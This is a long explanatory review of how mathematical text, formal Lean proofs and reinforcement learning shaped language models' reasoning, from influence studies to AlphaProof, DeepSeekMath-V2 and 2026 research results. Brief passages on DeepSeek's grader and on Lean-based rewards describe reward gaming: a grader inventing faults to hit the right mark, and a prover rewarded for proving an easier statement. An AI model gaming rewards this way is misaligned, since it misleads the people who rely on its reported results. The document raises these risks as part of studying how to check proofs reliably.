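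There is less support for the idea that models learn general reasoning. A passage's influence on one type of reasoning question mostly did not predict its influence on another type, even though all the questions were elementary mathematics. Code may be an exception, because it was unusually common among the influential passages for every type of question.

The method has several limits. Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining text, so the most influential documents may have been outside it. They think this is unlikely to explain their results, partly because the influential passages they found were clearly relevant. They also ignored the fine-tuning data, although the answers came from fine-tuned models. And they chose tasks that the models already got right at least 80 per cent of the time. A model might rely much more on close matches in its training data for olympiad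 problems.

If the finding holds more widely, developers do not need text that covers every possible problem. Ruis and colleagues suggest focusing on good examples of procedures from many kinds of reasoning, which is consistent with the textbook experiments, where variety helped. If the training data already had many pages about slopes, another would add very little, but a clear explanation of an unfamiliar method could add a lot.

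### Learning a concept that is missing from the examples

Research sometimes needs a new concept as well as a known procedure. As a very simple case, *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether a model that had learned arithmetic without zero could work out how zero behaves.

Their main models had 124 million parameters, the size of the original small GPT-2. The experiment had three steps:

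1. Some models first trained on ordinary English web text. The team had removed mathematical symbols and turned most numerals into words. Other models skipped this step.
2. All the models then trained on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10 and 20.
3. The test used sums that involve zero itself, such as 3 − 3 = 0 and 2 + 6 + 0 = 8.

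Every model failed the test, with or without language pretraining, but the models learned quickly once the team added some sums with zero to the training examples. The model pretrained on English got more than 60 per cent of the test right with 64 such sums, and over 90 per cent with 1,024. On average, it needed 48.5 per cent fewer of these sums than a model without language pretraining to reach the same accuracy.

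So ordinary prose with no equations made a mathematical concept easier to learn. This is evidence that language helps in learning mathematics, but it does not measure the value of mathematical text. The concept was also not entirely new to the model, because English text includes words such as "nothing", and the cleaning process would have turned a numeral 0 into "zero".

The failure without examples is also less surprising than it seems, because nothing in the training sums explains what 0 means on its own. A person who had only seen it at the end of 10 and 20 might not guess. When the team repeated the test with each of the other digits left out, they found that zero and nine were the hardest and digits in the middle of the range were easier. They suggest that a model can infer a missing digit between familiar ones more easily than one outside the range it has seen.

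### What small models can show about large ones

The experiment on zero used very small models that had to answer without writing out any steps. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake acknowledge that larger models and written reasoning might change the result. They also tested 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Pythia, which failed too. The pretraining data for both models already included zero, so the team replaced all the digits and signs with new symbols. Those models therefore had to connect a new symbol with a concept they had probably already learned, which is a different task from discovering the concept.

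Failures in small models have poorly predicted how large ones would perform, as with the 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark. Larger models may also generalise differently. Ruis and colleagues found that both models they studied relied less on individual documents for reasoning than for facts, and that the difference was greater in the larger model. In the GSM-Symbolic results, extra conditions lowered Gemma 2's score by about half but o1-preview's by only 2 points.

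Small models are useful for showing that an effect is possible, because researchers can control everything that goes into their training. The experiment on zero shows that prose without equations can speed up the learning of arithmetic, but it would be risky to assume that the saving is also about half for a large model learning an advanced concept.

### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training on mathematics alone improves a model's other abilities. They trained copies of the base version of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the same mathematical problems in different ways.

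The team trained two copies by supervised fine-tuning on solutions with correct final answers from a larger Qwen3 model. One copy's solutions were written in the larger model's "thinking" mode and the other's without it. The team trained a third copy by reinforcement learning. The last column of the table averages scores on four tests that need little reasoning, including conversation and following instructions.

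| Model | Mathematics, mean of four | Science | Programming | Planning | Medicine | Other tasks, mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7% | 42.6% | 29.7% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning, with thinking | 49.8% | 55.9% | 21.9% | 68.6% | 34.8% | 21.1% |
| Fine-tuning, without thinking | 32.3% | 48.7% | 23.5% | 69.3% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 57.7% | 40.6% | 65.4% | 40.2% | 53.2% |

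Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the scores in every column of the table. Fine-tuning raised the scores for science and planning but lowered them for programming, medicine and the other tasks. The model trained with reinforcement learning averages 51.0 per cent on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics, though the paper gives the average as 60.0.

Most of the average gain on these four tests comes from planning, where all three trained models improved by more than 50 points. The base model scored 10.7 per cent on planning and may have often failed to give a usable answer, which almost any training on orderly solutions could fix. Without the planning test, reinforcement learning raised the average by 9.5 points and fine-tuning with thinking by only 0.9.

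The losses from fine-tuning need similar caution. On two of the other tasks, the model fine-tuned with thinking scored 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. Scores this low suggest that it often answered in the wrong format, so they do not prove that it had lost the underlying ability. Either way, a model that no longer follows instructions is worse for users.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 public reasoning models from other developers. Those trained with reinforcement learning again carried their gains over to other tasks more consistently, but this is weaker evidence because the models also differ in size, data and starting point. The team measured transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics, which can mislead when a score starts very low. In the controlled experiment, reinforcement learning did better on three of the four tests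 of other reasoning, but its transfer score was 79.6 and that of fine-tuning without thinking was 741.5, almost entirely because of the planning test.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own solutions, changes the model less than fine-tuning does. As evidence, they found that it changed the model's next-token probabilities much less.

A second measure, of changes in the model's internal state, fits less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average change was 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for fine-tuning with thinking, yet the two methods' scores on those tasks differed by 32 points, so the size of the internal change cannot explain the whole difference in scores.

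The experiment also did not compare training on mathematics with training on another subject. If reinforcement learning on programming or logic puzzles raised scores on the same tests by as much, the benefit would come from practice in solving problems rather than from mathematics in particular. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short first stage of training on abstract, structured data improved later pretraining on language, code and mathematics, so some useful skills may come from text with no mathematical subject matter.

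Results from pretraining are also mixed. *Front-Loading Reasoning* reported gains in science and code from data that was only partly mathematical, and Zhao and colleagues found no consistent effect of mathematics on programming. A mixture that includes mathematical text can improve other abilities, but none of these experiments shows that adding more mathematical text reliably improves them.

Transfer may also depend on what the model already knows about the other subject, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment on combining skills. If so, a model trained heavily on mathematics would still need medical text before it could reason well about medicine.

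## What the systems that solve research problems learned from

In December 2024, Yang and colleagues asked whether more training on natural-language mathematics would let models solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, or even research problems. They doubted it would and thought formal systems were indispensable. Models have since solved problems of both kinds, so the claim can be tested against what those models learned from and how people checked their proofs.

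### How AlphaProof learned

Yang and colleagues' leading example was AlphaProof. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced it, the company attributed existing systems' weakness at mathematics to limited reasoning skills and limited training data. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes the full method.

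At the centre of AlphaProof is a neural network with 3 billion parameters. It reads the current state of a Lean proof, proposes next steps (called tactics) and estimates how many steps remain. The training ran as follows:

1. In pretraining, the network learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, which it went through about 50 times.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitated about 300,000 single proof steps from mathlib, which came to only about 5 million tokens.
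3. A separate language model, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, translated about 1 million problems from prose into about 80 million Lean statements.
4. In reinforcement learning, AlphaProof took one of these statements at a time and tried either to prove or to disprove it. A search guided by the network tried out sequences of tactics, and Lean confirmed any complete proof.
5. The network trained on the steps of its successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with some human steps from mathlib, and then attempted more statements.

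The program that selected the statements gave high priority to new ones and to those that AlphaProof had recently solved on some attempts but not others. It gave low priority to statements that AlphaProof always or never solved. The earlier calculation of mixed results uses the same principle.

Training on the same text fifty times would normally risk the harm that Kim and colleagues saw from too much repetition. Hubert and colleagues guarded against this with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and by hiding passages for the network to reconstruct.

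### Where its problems came from

AlphaProof needed a vast supply of problems to train on. According to Hubert and colleagues, mathematicians have written many orders of magnitude fewer problems in Lean than in prose, so the team needed autoformalization.

The translating model learned from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated into Lean by hand. The team then had it translate problems for which they already had an expert's version. If AlphaProof could prove the two versions equivalent, the team added the model's translation to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. Before the 2024 Olympiad, the model correctly translated 60 per cent of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems at the first try, with 81 per cent correct in algebra but only 33 per cent in combinatorics.

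Even a wrong translation was useful, because if the model turned a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof could practise by disproving it. The team therefore collected many different translations of each problem, which is how 1 million problems became 80 million.

So AlphaProof depended on prose for some of its pretraining text and for nearly all its practice problems. Silver and Sutton's account leaves out the second contribution.

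AlphaProof's reinforcement learning used the statements of problems and, where a problem asked for one, a plausible answer. It did not need written solutions. At a guessed 100 tokens each, a million statements would total 100 million tokens, less than a thousandth of Nemotron-CC-Math. AlphaProof is good evidence that a prover can get a great deal of practice from a small amount of prose, but much weaker evidence that more explanatory text would have helped. Hubert and colleagues call pretraining an "essential foundation" but report no run without it.

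### What formal practice achieved

The table shows how many problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation per problem, measured in time on one of Google's AI chips. The Olympiad column covers 258 past non-geometry problems. The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
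| 50 days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

For the extra training, a Gemini model generated hundreds of thousands of variations on a single problem, such as simpler cases and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof trained on those before returning to the original. No human corpus contains such material. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that a strong system can generate better practice material for itself than people have written.

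At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People and models trained on prose also contributed. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, although in a side experiment the translating model successfully translated three of them. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly refuted 99 per cent of the wrong ones for the first problem, but only 7 per cent for the sixth, the hardest of the contest.

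The formal approach also had a data shortage. Mathlib lacked so much Olympiad geometry that AlphaProof's developers could not state many of the problems in Lean. Hubert and colleagues add that contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research often requires new ones. They leave open whether their method would work for research.

### Gold medals in prose

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. Both scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. AlphaProof had taken two to three days for each solution. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

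This happened about seven months after Yang and colleagues asked whether the informal approach could get that far. The Nature paper on AlphaProof, published that November, still states that the Olympiad "has so far remained out of reach for current LLMs".

OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time, and said little about training data. Google DeepMind said it had trained a version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning methods that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. It had also given the model access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions and added general hints on Olympiad problems to the model's instructions.

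Supporters of more mathematical text can fairly cite that collection of solutions, since Google DeepMind thought it worth mentioning. But the company did not give the collection's size or say how much it helped. "Access" could also mean that the model consulted the solutions while working instead of training on them.

The results show that a model can solve Olympiad problems without using a proof checker as it works. It is less clear whether the two models learned from formal proofs in training, since both may have read plenty of Lean code in pretraining, and "theorem-proving data" could include formal proofs. A system whose developers published their method offers better evidence on whether a model can learn to write proofs from feedback on prose alone.

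### A model that grades proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, is such a system. Yang and colleagues had left open whether anyone could check prose proofs rigorously without a formal system. DeepSeek trained a language model to do the marking:

1. The team took about 17,500 proof problems from an online forum for competition mathematics, had a model attempt them, and asked experts to mark a sample of the attempts. A rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small gaps or slips 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0.
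2. A grading model learned by reinforcement learning to write a critique of each proof and give a mark. The closer its mark was to the expert's, the higher its reward.
3. A grader can reach the right mark by inventing a fault in a proof that happens to be bad. The team therefore trained a further check on whether the faults in each critique were real, and made the result part of the grader's reward.
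4. A proof-writing model then practised on problems, with the grader's mark as its main reward. It also had to assess its own proof, and about a quarter of the reward depended on an honest and accurate assessment.
5. As the proofs improved, they became harder to mark. The team ran the grader many times on each difficult proof, used the combined verdicts as new labels and retrained the grader on them. By the last rounds, this process had replaced the human markers.

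DeepSeek's finished model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. With a lot of computation, it also scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Solutions to both contests were online before the model's release, so it could have seen them in training, which could explain part of the results. This is unlikely to explain all of them, because a model that had only memorised solutions would not have needed so much computation.

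This answers a good part of the objection about verification. From at most a few thousand hours of expert marking, a model learned to give the feedback that Tao thought nobody could hire enough mathematicians to provide.

The answer is only partial because the grader makes mistakes, which matter most on the hardest problems. Suppose a grader accepts 95 per cent of correct proofs and 5 per cent of wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong then rises as the model succeeds less often.

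| Attempts that are correct | Accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 84% |

A model that solves a research problem once in a hundred attempts would mostly be rewarded for bad proofs. Grading each proof several times helps, but a plausible error can fool the same grader every time. A grader good enough for Olympiad problems might therefore be too weak for research, where success is rarer and errors are subtler. Lean does not have this problem as long as the statement is formalized correctly.

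### The October papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in mathematics. The journalist Stephanie Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, counts 722 papers. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, about a third of the results came with formal proofs.

By those figures, roughly 240 results had formal proofs and 480 had only prose, so people have to read the arguments for most of the release. That fits Mark Chen's statement in March that OpenAI had stayed with prose.

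The split does not show how the model found its proofs. A Lean file attached to a paper confirms the result whether the model worked in Lean from the start or its prose proof was translated into Lean afterwards. Lean may have played a part in training even when a paper has no Lean file.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Lean played a much larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof in November with the company's model Claude. Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

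The proof was 17 million lines of Lean that nobody had read in full. The communities that maintain Lean and mathlib certified it within a day. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Mathematicians usually write a proof in prose first and formalise it later, if at all, but in this case much of the prose came after the Lean proof. A team at Anthropic, again using Claude, cut the Lean proof to about 300,000 lines. Others directed models to write explanations of it, including one of 265 pages and one of 73. Without Lean, probably no one could have accepted the original so soon, or perhaps at all.

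Lean also helped to reject a proof. That same month, a mathematician claimed to have proved the hypothesis in a 940-page manuscript written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. A language model grading the manuscript might have found the same flaw, but its verdict would have been less convincing.

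A finished Lean proof shows little about how the argument was found. Claude is a general-purpose language model, and it may have planned in prose, tested steps in Lean as it went, or both. Testing steps in Lean improves the proof in progress but, unlike training on Lean's results, doesn't change the model.

### Turning the literature into formal mathematics

Until recently, few laboratories could have formalized a long research proof. In May 2026, Meta presented what it called a formalization of 26 mathematics textbooks, which Quanta Magazine describes as riddled with errors. By early September, Anthropic had used a large group of AI agents to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The work took 11 days and produced about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted it. In November, Anthropic said the same job now took 30 hours.

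The startup Axiom Math has since formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and the Stacks Project, a huge open textbook of algebraic geometry. While formalising the classification, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

These projects weaken the argument that formal mathematics is too scarce to learn from, because a laboratory can now produce it from prose very quickly. But they also depend on prose, since the agents translated arguments that people had already written for each other. More natural-language mathematics would give such a system more to translate, including in fields like algebraic geometry where Litt found models weak.

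If translating proofs into Lean took little effort, Lean could also be used to train models that reason in words. One model would write a proof in prose, a second would translate it, and the first model's reward would depend on whether Lean accepted the translation. The translation would need to be faithful, or the first model might be rewarded for proving an easier statement than the one it was given.

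### Where each system needed a checker

The cases differ in what rewarded the model during training and what convinced people afterwards.

| System or result | Reward for proofs in training | Check on the finished proofs |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Lean | Lean, then human judges |
| Olympiad gold medals, 2025 | Not published | Human markers |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | A grading model | Human markers |
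| OpenAI's October papers, 2026 | Not published | Lean for about a third |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Not published | Lean |

If Yang and colleagues' claim is that models cannot get beyond school mathematics without a formal checker in training, DeepSeekMath-V2 is strong evidence against it, at least up to Olympiad level. The claim remains untested for research mathematics because the table's middle column is blank for the systems that solve research problems. OpenAI and Anthropic could have used Lean heavily in training, or hardly at all.

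A more modest claim has held up well, namely that as proofs become too long for anyone to read, people need a formal system to know which ones to believe. Yang and colleagues also expected future models to reason in words and have a checker confirm the result, and the formally verified part of OpenAI's release is consistent with that.

Neither version is evidence against the usefulness of mathematical text. AlphaProof's problems came from prose, DeepSeek's grader was trained on written proofs marked by experts, and Axiom's agents used published papers and textbooks. The evidence on formal systems is about how to get reliable feedback, which a model could need no matter how much text it was trained on.

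### Algorithms, data and computation

Anthropic has given a partial account of where its recent gains came from. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining losses since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports his view that algorithmic progress has been fast enough to account for most of the growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, a common legal threshold for the most advanced models.

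Whether this counts against gains from more text depends on what "algorithmic" covers. Kaplan is contrasting algorithms with the computation in a training run, and in 机器之心's account he does not say whether better data counts as algorithmic. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish drew the same contrast that day and attributed much of the recent gain to improved algorithms and not just more computation.

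Researchers often use the term "algorithmic progress" broadly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as a fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability "through better algorithms or data", and calls the term a bit of a misnomer. On that definition, a cleaner mathematical corpus would count as algorithmic progress even if the training code did not change.

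Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of newer text and newer training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe and a public body of text, and trained small models on different combinations. Newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, meaning that a model trained on the 2025 text could reach the same scores with about a twelfth of the computation. Newer recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient.

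This is fairly direct evidence that data accounts for much of the gain, but it comes from very small training runs. The largest used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold that Anthropic mentions. The ten tests were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, and the newer text covered all subjects, not just mathematics. A run that small would normally use only a few billion tokens, so the gain probably came more from better text than from a larger supply of it. If the same is true of mathematics, Patel and Han's result supports selecting better text over collecting more.

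### The same loss, different ability

Kaplan's figures also roughly indicate how much of the progress came after pretraining. The capability score in the table is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. The two companies' losses cannot be compared, because the companies measure them on different text.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
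| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same pretraining loss, which Kaplan points out does not depend on reinforcement learning. The gain must therefore have come mostly from what happened after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. For the period when models first became good at competition mathematics, these results support the researchers who consider practice more important than more text.

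Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 for three models in a row, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 in Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. An unreleased model from November reached a loss of 0.225 and scored 186.3. So pretraining was improving quickly again in the year that models began to solve famous open problems.

Better data, a better architecture, a larger model or longer training could each lower the loss, so the timing, though suggestive, does not point to mathematical text in particular. The research group METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 without a matching acceleration in the capability index, so the two are only loosely linked. And OpenAI measures its loss on its own code, which may be a poor indicator of how well a model predicts a proof.

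### What the laboratories have not published

Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share even their losses, and IT之家 reports that they usually keep training computation secret for competitive reasons. They reveal even less about their training text. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many mathematical tokens it trained its best models on, how many of those were synthetic, or how often it repeated them.

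Those numbers would be of limited help, because every system in this record learned from a large amount of mathematical prose and none has a published counterpart that learned from less. AlphaProof comes closest to an exception, since it produced most of its own proofs, but it too started from a model pretrained on mathematical text. Claude might still have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis with half as much mathematics in its pretraining, or one more good collection of research papers might have let it do so months earlier.
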